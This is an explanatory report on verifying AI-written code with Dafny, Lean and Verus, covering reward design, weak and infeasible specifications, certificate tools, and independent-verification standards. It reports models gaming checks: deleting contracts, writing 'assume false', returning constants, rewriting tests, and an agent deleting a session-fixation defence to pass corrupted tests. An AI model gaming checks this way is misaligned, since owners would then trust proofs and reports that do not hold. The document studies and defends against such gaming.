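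Ω gives partial credit for an unfinished proof and runs from 0 to 1. The training environment sorts the proof obligations into categories, works out the fraction proved in each, and takes a weighted average. When the agent writes both code and proof, postconditions have a weight of 1.0, preconditions and safety conditions 0.5, and loop invariants and termination 0.25. If a task had four postcondition obligations and two safety obligations, an attempt that proved three of the postconditions and both safety conditions would score (1.0 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5, or about 0.83. The environment counts the obligations before the agent starts, so the agent gains nothing by setting itself easier ones.

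The weights produce this ordering:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with specification and proof intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete | 0 to 1 |
| Specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof relies on a forbidden assumption | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues illustrate their tasks with an array search whose contract resembles B, except that returning the array's length means "not found". The contract has three clauses. The result must lie between 0 and the length, it must be a position of x if it is less than the length, and no earlier position may hold x. Deleting the third clause turns the contract into the equivalent of A, and a program that always returns the length then verifies. Under this reward, that program would score at most 1 − 1 = 0, while an honest, complete solution would score 3.

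The ordering has a small flaw. An altered specification can score 0, the same as an honest attempt that proves nothing, and always scores higher than no submission. An agent that can honestly prove at least one obligation is still better off doing so.

In one logged attempt, the model was asked to remove the odd numbers from an array and submitted an almost empty file, similar to the empty program in the argument for separate authorship. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove. The integrity check detected that the contract had been removed, and the attempt scored 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. The model had been reasoning about a missing invariant just before submitting, so the removal was probably a mistake. On its next attempt, it restored the contract, added the invariant and succeeded.

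The largest model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on 124 DafnyBench tasks that were kept out of training and required it to write both the code and the proof. Its rate of integrity failures fell to nearly zero. But much of the rise in success came from other parts of the method. Training in the same environment with a simpler reward, which gave 1 for a sound proof and 0 for anything else, reached only 71.0%, so partial credit accounts for most of the difference between the two rewards. Training without a second model that helped write proof annotations reached 88.7%.

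Ma and colleagues report no training run without the integrity check, so the effect of the check alone is unknown. It probably had some effect, because a submission counts as a success only if it passes the check, and a model that stops altering contracts will pass more often. The initial failure rate of 10% to 45% overstates how often models tampered with contracts, because in tasks that allow changes only to annotations, the check also rejects edits to the code. In one logged case, the model had only rewritten a `for` loop as a `while` loop.

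### How an agent can object to a bad specification

Sometimes no program can meet the frozen specification. One DafnyBench task includes a method that takes natural numbers x and y, with y − x greater than 2, and must return a natural number z such that x < z² < y. When x is 4 and y is 8, no such z exists, because 2² is 4 and 3² is 9.

The model in Ma and colleagues' experiment worked out that the contract was impossible, explained the problem in a comment and wrote `assume false`. Dafny accepted the program. The integrity check rejected the assumption and also found that the model had dropped a required method, so the score was 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. The model's diagnosis was correct and its comment was honest, but the environment had no action for reporting an impossible contract. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass.

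An agent in this position could instead prove that the specification is unsatisfiable. It has to give an input that meets the precondition and prove that no output meets the postcondition for that input. Here the input is x = 4, y = 8. A verifier can check this proof like any other, so the owner does not have to trust the agent.

In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) present a system that writes code with loops and mutable variables and proves it correct in Lean. They count such a disproof as a solved task because some benchmark specifications may be unsatisfiable. Their best result, 74.1% on the Verina benchmark, therefore combines proofs and disproofs, and the share of tasks with a verified program may be lower. In a working project, the disproof would go back to the owner, who could repair the contract above by requiring that a square number lie between x and y.

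An objection without a checked proof is harder to judge. Strelbytska and colleagues asked an agent to prove that a protocol for coordinating several computers never has two leaders in the same term. The agent refused and described a ten-step run in which one computer voted twice and two leaders emerged. The AI reviewer retraced the run and found its first step was impossible. The specification required the set of messages to equal two different sets at once, so with three or more computers the protocol could never leave its starting state. The reviewer rejected the objection, and the agent then proved the property in one more round.

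The property was true only because no computer in a group of two or more could ever become a candidate for leader. The double voting the agent had complained about was also a real defect, but the first defect kept it from occurring. An owner who saw only the finished proof would have missed both defects, which is a good reason to send owners the objections a reviewer rejects as well as those it accepts. Strelbytska and colleagues say their system still cannot reliably distinguish a false property from a true one that is too hard to prove.

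Disproof helps only when a specification is too strong. If it is too weak, many programs meet it, so the agent has nothing to disprove and no reason to object.

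## Programs that satisfy a specification without doing the job

An agent can leave the specification untouched and still submit a degenerate implementation, which is a program that provably meets its specification but does not do the intended job. For example, the function that always returns −1 meets specification A without searching the array. It does not alter any contract or assume anything false, so there is nothing in it for Comparator and similar integrity checks to reject.

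### A model that learned to return zero

Training can reward programs of this kind. For the May 2026 MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Max Tan trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write Dafny. Each task had an English description, a contract and a method with an empty body. Tan used 618 tasks for training and held back 265 for validation. A submission earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The specification was fixed, because the reward program compared each submission's contract with the original and gave 0 if it had changed. Submissions that assumed "false" or switched verification off also earned 0.

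The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to a best of 0.581 after 430 steps. Code that only compiles earns 0.1, so the average reward can overstate the share of tasks that the model verified. That share was at most 2% before training. At the best step, it was 58% if none of the other submissions compiled, and about 53% if all of them did (0.53 + 0.1 × 0.47 ≈ 0.58).

Tan then read the submissions for five validation tasks that the training software had logged. The contract for one task, "Cowbell Packing", required only that the result be at least zero. The model submitted a single line, `result := 0`, and Dafny correctly accepted it. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm, and its contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The task file defined that function in full, as ab − a − b + 1, so the model called the function and returned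 its value.

Tan counts both as specification hacking, but the cowbell program is useless to an owner, while the farm program returns the area that the contract asks for. The leaked function spoiled only the exercise, which was meant to make the model work out the formula. A leak would do more harm in de Moura's scheme, where the specification is a simple, slow program and the agent has to write a fast one. The agent could meet that specification by calling the slow program instead of writing a fast one. In Dafny, an owner can prevent this by declaring the specification's function as ghost code, which the running program cannot call.

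Nobody knows how much of the rise in reward came from such programs. The diagnosis rests on five of the 265 tasks, and Tan presents it as a way to find out what went wrong, not how often. The tasks came from a larger collection introduced in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which also gives examples of poor specifications. One of these, for convolution (an operation that combines two lists of numbers), fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length would satisfy it.

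Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 score every Dafny task in the collection on how faithful its contract was to the English, how much of the solution the contract revealed, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. Tasks from APPS, the set of programming problems behind the first run, had the lowest pass rate, at 29% (196 of 677), compared with 58% for the rest. Some tasks were rejected only for being too easy, so the rejection rates overstate how many contracts were weak.

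A new run on the filtered tasks peaked at a reward of 0.247 and ended at 0.097. This fits the view that weak contracts had inflated the earlier scores, but the new tasks were also harder and required a different output format. Later, a larger model that could revise its work after reading Dafny's error messages raised its verified share from 9.7% to 31.1%.

The pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues built gives a better estimate of how often programs meet a specification without doing the job. It requires every method to have a postcondition that mentions a function or predicate defined in the specification. This rule excludes missing postconditions but allows weak ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the postcondition uses a predicate from the specification, `MaxCorrect`, that accepts any number that is zero or greater. A program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]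 then passes both the rule and the verifier. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the samples that passed both failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were sound, those programs met specifications that did not match the task, although many may have been wrong only on unusual inputs.

### Weak, strong, vacuous and infeasible specifications

It is possible to define what is wrong with the cowbell contract without mentioning cowbells. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, start from the set of outputs that a specification allows for a given input. With P for the precondition and Q for the postcondition, as before, that set is

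Allowed(x) = { y : Q(x, y) }.

They then define four kinds of specification, assuming that programs are deterministic:

- **Strong:** some input satisfies P, and Allowed(x) has exactly one member for every x that satisfies P.
- **Weak:** Allowed(x) has more than one member for some x that satisfies P.
- **Vacuous:** no input satisfies P.
- **Infeasible:** Allowed(x) is empty for some x that satisfies P.

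In the array search, the input [5, 5] with x = 5 has three allowed outputs under A, two under C and one under B. A and C are therefore weak. B is strong because x has only one first position in any array that contains it. The DafnyBench contract that asks for a whole number whose square lies between x and y is infeasible because no such number exists for some inputs, such as 4 and 8. It is also weak, since for 0 and 10 the answer can be 1, 2 or 3.

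A weak specification is not necessarily bad. C may be all that the calling code needs, whereas A lets a program miss x altogether. Both get the same label because the definitions depend only on the specification, not on what anyone wanted.

A strong specification is not necessarily a good one, as the postcondition r = −1 showed earlier. A also becomes strong if its author adds a precondition that x is not in the array. The only allowed output is then −1, so a function that always returns −1 satisfies it. The definitions ignore every input that the precondition excludes, so a precondition that excludes too much can hide a loose postcondition. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a real example, an AI-written contract for a Java method that swaps upper and lower case. The contract needed a stricter postcondition and a precondition that allowed more inputs. Fixing only the postcondition could have made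 the contract strong while leaving some inputs uncovered.

### How to prove that a specification is strong or weak

Silva and colleagues' tool, also called DafnyCert, tries to produce a certificate for each specification, in the form of a Dafny file that anyone can recheck.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool writes a harness, a short extra method that takes two copies of the same valid input. The harness calls the program once on each copy and has a single postcondition, that the two results are equal. Dafny ignores a method's body when it checks a call, so all it knows about the results r₁ and r₂ is that each satisfies Q. If the harness verifies, then for every x that satisfies P,

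Q(x, r₁) and Q(x, r₂) together imply r₁ = r₂.

That means the specification allows at most one output. The certificate also contains a verified program, so the specification allows at least one.

The proof for specification B is short. If x is absent, both results are −1, and if x is present, both are its first position. The harness fails for C because C allows both 0 and 1 on [5, 5]. But a failed harness does not prove that a specification is weak, because Dafny sometimes cannot prove a true statement without hints. One strong contract in the study required each element of the output list to be the sum of two neighbouring inputs. Dafny could not prove that two lists with equal elements are equal until the certificate included hints stating this.

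A vacuous specification would also pass the harness, since a claim about all valid inputs is true when there are none. DafnyCert therefore adds `assert false` to the end of the harness and rejects the certificate if Dafny can prove it. This catches some contradictory preconditions but not all, so Silva and colleagues have to assume that valid inputs exist.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a similar check for mathematics in Lean. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and tests whether the proof still works. The paper introduced this check after finding a theorem about Fresnel integrals whose assumptions contradicted each other. The theorem's translation back into English had passed as faithful to the original English statement despite the contradiction.

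A certificate that a specification is weak needs a second program that verifies against the same contract, and a valid input on which the two programs give different outputs. Because both programs verified, both outputs satisfy the postcondition Q, so the specification allows at least two outputs for that input.

One of the study's examples concerns a ladder. Given the heights of its rungs and the longest step that a climber can take, a method has to return the smallest number of extra rungs that would make the ladder climbable. The contract requires only that the result be at least zero. The original program goes up from the floor, and wherever a gap is longer than the longest step, it adds

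(gap − 1) / longest step, rounded down.

For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the gap is 463, so the original program returns 462. DafnyCert replaced the program's whole body with `result := 0`, and the new program verified even though it returned 0 for the same ladder. The benchmark that supplied this contract had labelled it strong. The contract has the same postcondition as Cowbell Packing, and the program that exposes the contract's weakness is the same one Tan's model learned to write.

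An owner can judge such a certificate without reading formal logic, by deciding whether 0 is an acceptable answer for that ladder. C would get a certificate too, because one program could search the array from the front and another from the back, and on [5, 5] they would return 0 and 1. If the owner accepts both answers, C can stay as it is.

Nobody has to trust whoever made the certificate, because a separate validator checks it. The validator regenerates the file from the original source and requires everything outside a few marked gaps to match exactly. It also rejects unproved assumptions inside the gaps and runs Dafny on the result. The trusted base is the validator and Dafny, including Dafny's compiler when the certificate depends on running the two programs.

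### Searching for useless programs on purpose

The weakness certificate turns the agent's shortcut into a test the owner can run. DafnyCert looks for the second program using *MutDafny* (2025), a tool that makes small changes to a verified program and checks whether the altered versions still verify. Many of the versions that verify behave the same as the original, so DafnyCert runs each one and the original on up to 200 valid inputs and looks for a difference.

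Silva and colleagues added nine kinds of change to the tool. The crudest replaces a method's whole body with default values. In a sample of 491 methods, 431 had weak contracts, and this change alone exposed 69% of them. Most of the weak contracts would therefore have accepted a program that ignored its input.

The full study covered 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks. The tool certified 3,570 of them automatically, 515 as strong and 3,055 as weak. The median time was 2.6 seconds for a strong contract and 35 seconds for a weak one. The researchers completed four of the remaining certificates by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which finished them for about $90. All of them passed the validator.

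The results often contradicted the benchmarks' own labels. VeriEquivBench, a collection of programming problems translated into Dafny, labels 359 single-method files "strong", but DafnyCert found that 252 of them (70.2%) were weak. The label meant only that a model had been asked for a strong specification. Nobody had assessed the contracts before labelling them.

The selection effect described earlier may explain part of the 70.2%. The study left out 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, so weak contracts were probably overrepresented among those that remained. The figure is a poor estimate of how often models write weak specifications, but it shows what can be left after a process discards everything that fails to verify.

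People make the same mistake less often. In Dafny-Synthesis, 19 of 218 contracts were weak even though human annotators had labeled them "strong". The annotators also rejected one contract that DafnyCert proved strong. They were right to, because the only output the contract allowed was not the one the task described.

The owner learns little when the automatic search finds nothing, and only a harness that verifies can rule out a second output. The search missed 268 contracts that later turned out to be weak. In 107 of these cases it never found a valid input to try, and in 96 it tried at least 50 inputs without finding a difference. For 21 weak contracts, every altered program failed to verify, which made the contracts look as strict as possible.

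Language models can look for less obvious faults. *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence* (2026) gives a model a task in English and a deliberately weakened Verus contract, and asks for a short Rust expression that verifies but does the wrong thing. In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to a benchmark that scores model-written Lean specifications. They have several older models write specifications and a more capable model write programs to exploit gaps in them. Whenever a program produces a wrong output that the specification accepts, they add the output to the benchmark's tests.

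The average number of wrong outputs per task rose from about 13 to 1,114, and GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.8% to 44.4%. The new benchmark also tests more valid and invalid inputs, so specifications that accept wrong outputs may not explain the whole drop. But the attacks targeted specifications written by other models, so GPT-5.5's drop suggests that different models leave some of the same gaps.

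The gaps in a specification can be narrower than a missing postcondition. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests model-written specifications with inputs that programming contestants devised to break each other's code. Some of the specifications accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor when the task required pairs without one, and others accepted rectangles that were not the best available. An owner who tested a specification only with an empty program or one that returns a constant would miss faults like these.

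### Faults in systems that experts had verified

Experts also leave gaps in specifications. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015) presented distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, including a server replicated across several computers. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and the server's code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers later disabled the code that removes duplicates, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a fault. But a user who read "proved correct" and expected each payment to go through once would have been relying on behavior that the proof did not guarantee.

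*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) later searched more systematically and found ten specification faults in six open-source verified systems. The systems' developers confirmed all ten. In one system, an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, the contracts for the main `Encrypt` and `Decrypt` methods constrained only part of a complicated output, so a version that returned a single zero byte for every input would have verified. In daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, the specification allowed two operations to return an error every time.

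Goldweber and colleagues used three methods. The simplest checks whether the postconditions mention the inputs and outputs. It would flag a sorting specification that requires the output to be in order but never mentions the input, because a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

Another method is to write small proofs about particular examples, much as a programmer writes tests. An owner might try to prove that the sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the sorted form of [42, 1, 500]. If that proof fails, the owner tries to prove that the specification accepts this wrong answer, and a successful proof shows that the specification is flawed. Unlike DafnyCert, which needs a program that already verifies, neither method needs a finished program, so an owner can use both before the agent starts work.

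When a verified program exists, IronSpec can also make the specification slightly stricter and run the old proof again. If the proof still passes, the program does more than the original specification required. The researchers examined 61 stricter versions that passed, drawn from all the specifications they tested, including some with planted faults. They judged that 13 pointed to intentional looseness, as in C. Finding the fault in the file server took them one to two hours, while a full set of example proofs for the largest systems took days.

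Some faults lay in assumptions about the outside world. QBFT is a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its specification assumed that a malicious computer could not pass on certain signed data it had received, but a real attacker could. When the researchers removed this restriction, the safety proof failed. Another fault gave attackers too much power by letting them use signatures they had never received. The original proof had succeeded because the two faults cancelled each other out.

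In most of these systems the code seemed sound. The people who wrote it knew what it was for and did more than the specification required. A proving agent may have little besides the specification to go on, and training like Tan's rewards it only for a successful proof. A gap in the specification that does no harm while experts write the code can therefore become a fault in the program when an agent writes it.

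### Tasks that no honest program can complete

A task can also have requirements that no program can meet. Many coding tasks come with an English description and a set of tests. If the two contradict each other, an agent judged by the tests can pass only by submitting a program that violates the description. In an example from *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), the description required the agent to keep a defence against session fixation, an attack on user logins, but the tests had been corrupted to contradict that requirement. The agent deleted the defence and reported that every test passed.

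SpecGuard tries to prove that such a conflict exists before an agent attempts the task. One AI agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean function that computes the intended result. Another translates the tests into Lean, and a third matches each test to an input of the function. Lean then tries to establish that

there is no program f that satisfies both Spec(f) and Test(f).

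Suppose the description asks for the first position of x, as B does, and a corrupted test expects 1 for the array [5, 5]. The function returns 0, so any program that agrees with it fails the test. Lean can confirm this by calculation.

Biyani and Dvijotham corrupted the tests of 349 real software tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard produced a Lean proof of the conflict in 51.1% of cases and found other evidence, by running the specification, in about 6% more. The table compares SpecGuard with the same model used as a judge, based on a majority vote of five judgments.

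| Verdict on tasks with a real conflict | SpecGuard | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Inconclusive | 34.9% | 0% |
| No conflict | 8.1% | 39.8% |

The judge found slightly more of the conflicts and raised fewer false alarms on tasks with sound tests (2.3% against 6.0%). SpecGuard's advantage is that it seldom clears a broken task, because it reports most of its failures as inconclusive. It also gives the owner a proof to inspect. Running SpecGuard with Claude Fable 5 gave the highest detection rate, 72.8%.

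The proof shows only that the two translations conflict. In an audit of 60 certified conflicts, the researchers judged 52 of the translations faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. One possible cause of error is that a Lean function has to return a single answer. If a description is as loose as C, both 0 and 1 are correct for [5, 5], but the function can return only one, so SpecGuard could "prove" a conflict with a test that expects the other. SpecGuard also certified a conflict in 32% of runs where the disputed test concerned behaviour missing from the description, so some certificates do seem to go beyond the description.

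The researchers also collected 22 conflicts that arose naturally in projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SpecGuard reported nine of them, eight with Lean proofs, and was inconclusive on twelve. It wrongly found no conflict in the remaining one, so for an owner, a "no conflict" result does not guarantee that a task is sound.

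## Independent verification and separation of duties

Somebody must decide what to do about an inconclusive SpecGuard result, a failed proof or a rejected objection. That person may share the author's misunderstanding, face a deadline, or be the author. Engineers, aviation bodies and accountants wrote rules for such cases long before AI wrote code. The rules address different threats (error, pressure and fraud), and some apply to AI better than others.

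### Technical, managerial and financial independence

In independent verification and validation, someone other than the developer examines a project's software. NASA's *IV&V Overview* defines verification as checking that software fulfils its requirements, and validation as checking that it meets the customer's needs. Both include reading and testing as well as proof. A program such as Dafny does only verification.

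The engineering body IEEE (2005) set out three kinds of independence in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012:

- **Technical:** the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem.
- **Managerial:** a separate organisation is responsible for the checking. It chooses what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** an organisation independent of the developers controls the checkers' budget.

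Technical independence helps catch mistakes, especially those "overlooked by those too close to the solution". The other two kinds of independence protect the checkers from pressure, since a developer who controls their schedule or money can end an inconvenient check without disputing its results.

The standard also recommends that checkers who share a tool with the developers test it for faults that could hide errors in the software. It exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long record, for which the most important step is to verify the input data. In a proof workflow, the owner and the proving agent usually share the verifier, and its input includes the specification. So an owner with good reason to trust Lean would still have to check the specification.

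IEEE describes five common arrangements, which differ in how much of each kind of independence they provide.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
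| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not the same people | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, mainly checking that the team follows procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations generally demand the classical form where a failure could cost lives or a mission, or cause large social or financial losses.

NASA's independent verification programme grew out of recommendations by the commission on the 1986 Challenger accident, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014). Two years after the accident, a National Research Council review found that the company that wrote the Space Shuttle's software had also verified it. The council recommended that organisations outside the Shuttle programme do the verification instead.

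A separate budget can still be too small. In fiscal 2014, NASA identified 17 projects for independent checking and could pay for 13. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it another way. About a third of the $37.5 million the programme spent in 2013 went on buildings and administration. Beard, of the West Virginia newspaper *The Dominion Post*, reported that the president's budget request for fiscal 2026 would cut the programme's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million.

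### Mixed evidence from NASA projects

The least favorable results for independent verification come from an experiment at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which Page presented in *Methodology Evaluation* in 1981. Two satellite-support projects had an independent team that checked requirements and design, ran separate system tests, and reported problems without fixing them. Page compared them with two similar earlier projects that had no such team.

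Requirements errors fell by 84% to 90% as a share of all errors recorded from the start of coding. Complex design errors did not become rarer, and the delivered software was no better. Both projects had more errors in operation than the average of 0.5 to 0.6 per thousand lines. They also cost about 85% more than the earlier pair, although the checkers' own effort was only 16% to 18% of the development effort. Page blamed the extra cost partly on interactions between the two teams and admitted that a first attempt had involved many mistakes.

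In a later NASA-funded study, two groups worked from the same requirements, but only one had an independent checking team. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) reports that the group with the checking team found errors earlier, removed them faster and built a substantially more robust product. *Verification and Validation Without Independence* (Arthur and Nance, 2000) reports that this group found errors a full phase earlier and spent half as much effort removing them. It also cites an estimate that independent checking adds 10% to 18% to development costs. Because the study compared only two groups, differences in skill could account for some of the result.

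*A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) reports 695 errors that independent checkers found in software for updating Shuttle data on launch day. The checkers found 88% of their errors before coding began where the developers had produced the usual requirements and design documents, and 25% where some of those documents were missing. The study had no data on severity or cost, so its conclusion that the checking saved money relies on other people's estimates.

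Some claims about savings are weaker still. NASA once credited its programme with saving $1.6 billion, but *Rocket science and big money* points out that this figure came from multiplying the $19 million spent in 2006 by an assumed return of 83 to 1.

There is stronger evidence that independent verification finds misunderstood requirements early than that it improves the finished product or saves money. Finding them early is the more useful benefit for verified software, because a verifier doesn't catch misunderstood requirements. The results on documents also favour AI workflows with a written specification, because checkers can read it before any code exists.

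Independent teams can still communicate with each other. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) found the greatest value in constant feedback between developers and checkers. An owner who freezes a specification and ignores the proving agent's objections would lose that benefit.

### What aviation requires someone else to check

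DO-178C, the main guidance for software on civil aircraft, sets independence requirements for individual checks. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) explains that DO-178C sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect a fault could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, and for some of these, someone other than the item's developer must do the checking. A tool may replace that person if its check is equivalent.

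| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

At Levels C and D, only quality assurance, which audits whether the team followed its plans, must be independent. At Level B, someone else must also confirm, among other things, that the software requirements agree with those of the whole system and that the source code agrees with the detailed requirements. Level A also requires independent confirmation that the test procedures and results are correct.

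The main threat here is error. The guidance does not require a separate company or budget for independence, so a colleague can provide it. At the top two levels, however, the requirements need independent checking as well as the code. If an owner wrote a specification alone and handed it to a proving agent, different parties would have written the specification and the proof, but nobody independent would have checked the specification.

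DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, addresses that gap. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* describes the supplement as changing and adding to DO-178C's objectives for projects that use techniques such as theorem proving. One addition is that when a team translates requirements into formal notation, a review or analysis must show that the formal statement is a conservative representation of the original, so that proving the formal version is enough to establish the informal one. Specification A for the array search would fail such a review, because a program can meet A and still miss an element that is in the array.

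The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) is an explanatory paper without official force. It says that, at the two strictest levels of tool approval, the people who developed a tool should not also write its validation cases. By the same reasoning, an AI that wrote the program for comparing specifications should not also write that program's tests.

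It is hard to tell from a good safety record how much independence itself contributes to aviation safety, because developers apply it together with dozens of other objectives. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, considered evidence that DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, was effective and discussed possible explanations. Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct the argument for DO-178C, and found the reasons linking its evidence to its conclusions difficult to discern. They also found that the argument relies fundamentally on the system requirements given to the software team, so DO-178C assumes that those requirements are good enough, just as a proof about AI-written code assumes that the owner's specification is.

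### Why one person may not make and approve a change

Accountants separate duties mainly to prevent fraud. A clerk who can both add a supplier and approve payments can invent a supplier and pay it. If the two powers belong to different people, the clerk needs an accomplice, who may refuse or report the attempt. The rule applies to every clerk, whether or not anyone suspects them.

Change control applies the same idea to software. One person writes a change, another approves it, and the release system accepts only the approved version. The author must not be able to edit the change after approval, approve it from a second account, or bypass the release system. A log that neither person can alter lets an auditor confirm that two people took part. Strelbytska and colleagues built a gatekeeper that applies change control to a proving agent, using separate accounts and a signed log. It works whether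 the agent makes a mistake or cheats.

The benefit is hard to measure, since a fraud that nobody attempted leaves no record. The reasoning holds as long as the second person examines the change, because someone who approves everything without reading it deters only people who expect a real review.

### Which AI systems count as independent

Managerial independence is easy to apply to AI agents. The owner, rather than the proving agent, chooses which checks to run, and the checker reports its findings directly to the owner. Financial independence needs some adapting because an AI has no salary. The nearest equivalents are its computing budget and its training reward. A checker has little independence if the delivery team can cut its budget, or if its training rewarded it for approving finished work.

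Technical independence is the hardest to provide. Two instances of one model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Clearing a model's context, the text it is working from, and then giving it the second role has much the same effect as using a second instance. Either way, the checker works without the author's reasoning but with the same knowledge and tendencies. Unlike a second instance, a single agent with a cleared context may still have files, stored notes and passwords from its first role.

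Writing the specification in a fresh context still helps, because an instance that never sees the program cannot copy its faults. The models that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes copied such faults into their specifications. Whoever writes the specification should therefore have no access to the program.

Two models from one company have different weights but probably share training data and methods. They also share a vendor, which would have the conflict of interest that de Moura warned about if it supplied both the code and the check. Using models from different companies removes the common vendor but not all the common training data, and how often those models make the same mistakes has to be measured.

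| Arrangement | What author and checker still share | Access rights needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model with its context cleared | Weights, and anything saved from the first role | New credentials and an empty workspace for each role |
| Two instances of one model | Weights | Separate accounts, with no access to each other's notes |
| Two models from one company | Vendor, and probably much of the training | Separate accounts, and a log that the owner controls |
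| Models from two companies | Some public training data | The same |
| A person and a model | Whatever the model has told the person | Only the person can approve a new specification |

In every arrangement, the proving agent needs to read the specification and to write code and proofs. It should not be able to write to the specification, the checking scripts or the log. The reviewer needs to read everything but write only a verdict.

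With those rights in place, even two instances of one model can satisfy the mechanical part of separation of duties, because a file permission restricts every model in the same way. They are much weaker where approval depends on judgement, because two copies of a model that learned the same shortcut can both accept it without communicating, whereas two dishonest employees have to find each other and agree on a plan. By IEEE's standard, two instances run by one development team would be closest to the internal form of independence. They would meet DO-178C's requirement for another person only if the developer could show that the checking instance was a tool equivalent to a person.

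### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells access-management and security software, has gone further than most companies in removing people from code review. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes a three-person team, founded in July 2025, whose rules bar people from writing or reviewing code. People write specifications and curate test scenarios, and AI agents do the rest. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration before the company described its method publicly, compared it to a "dark factory", in which nobody looks at the code.

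The team began with ordinary tests. Its agents soon found that the line `return true` passes a narrowly written test, much as a function that always returns −1 passes specification A. McCarthy also notes that an agent can rewrite a test stored with the code to match the code. In response, the team wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them where the coding agents cannot see them. The scenarios run thousands of times an hour against AI-built replicas of services such as Slack and Jira.

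The agent should be able to read a frozen specification but not a hidden scenario, and it should not be able to change either. It needs to read the specification to prove that the code meets it, and this does no harm because the proof has to cover every valid input. Scenarios cover only a limited number of cases, so an agent that read them could write code that works for those cases alone.

StrongDM measures success by "satisfaction", the fraction of observed runs that would probably satisfy the user, often with an AI as judge. This score depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. If 95 of 100 scenarios for the array search looked for a value that was not there, a function that always returns −1 would score 95%. A verifier using specification C would reject that function, because a single array that contains x is enough to violate the specification. But scenarios can test whether a product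 is convenient or makes sense to its users, which few specifications could express. McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores or defect rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the method works.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology both builds and inspects the software. A human tester is useful partly because they make different assumptions from the programmer, and that difference shrinks when AI does both jobs. The objection is sound, although McCarthy does not say whether the same model writes and judges the code. The paper goes too far in saying that nobody looked at the work, since by its own account people design the specifications and curate the scenarios. They examine what the software should do and how it behaves, but not how it is built.

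StrongDM's description mentions no separate organisation or budget for the checking, which suggests IEEE's internal form of independent verification at best. IEEE lists "loss of system security and safety" among catastrophic consequences, so a serious fault in an access-management product could belong in the top two of IEEE's four risk levels, for which it describes more independent arrangements. If people owned the specification, a proof that the code meets it would replace the AI judge's decision on every property in the specification, but the AI judge would still decide on anything the specification left out.

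### Rules for reviewing AI-written code

Stanford Law School's larger complaint is that no rules exist for software made this way. No industry standard defines an adequate satisfaction score, no audit method exists for agent-built software tested against replicas, and no purchasing checklist covers whether the coding and testing agents share blind spots. If the software fails, responsibility could fall on the engineers, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Sellers still use the same liability disclaimers they used when people read the code.

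General standards have changed less than software development has. IEEE (2025) published the current edition of standard 1012 in August 2025. Its summary describes processes that suit any way of organising development and does not mention AI-written code. Under NASA's *SWE-141*, a project's category and risk class determine whether it must have independent checking, regardless of who or what wrote the software.

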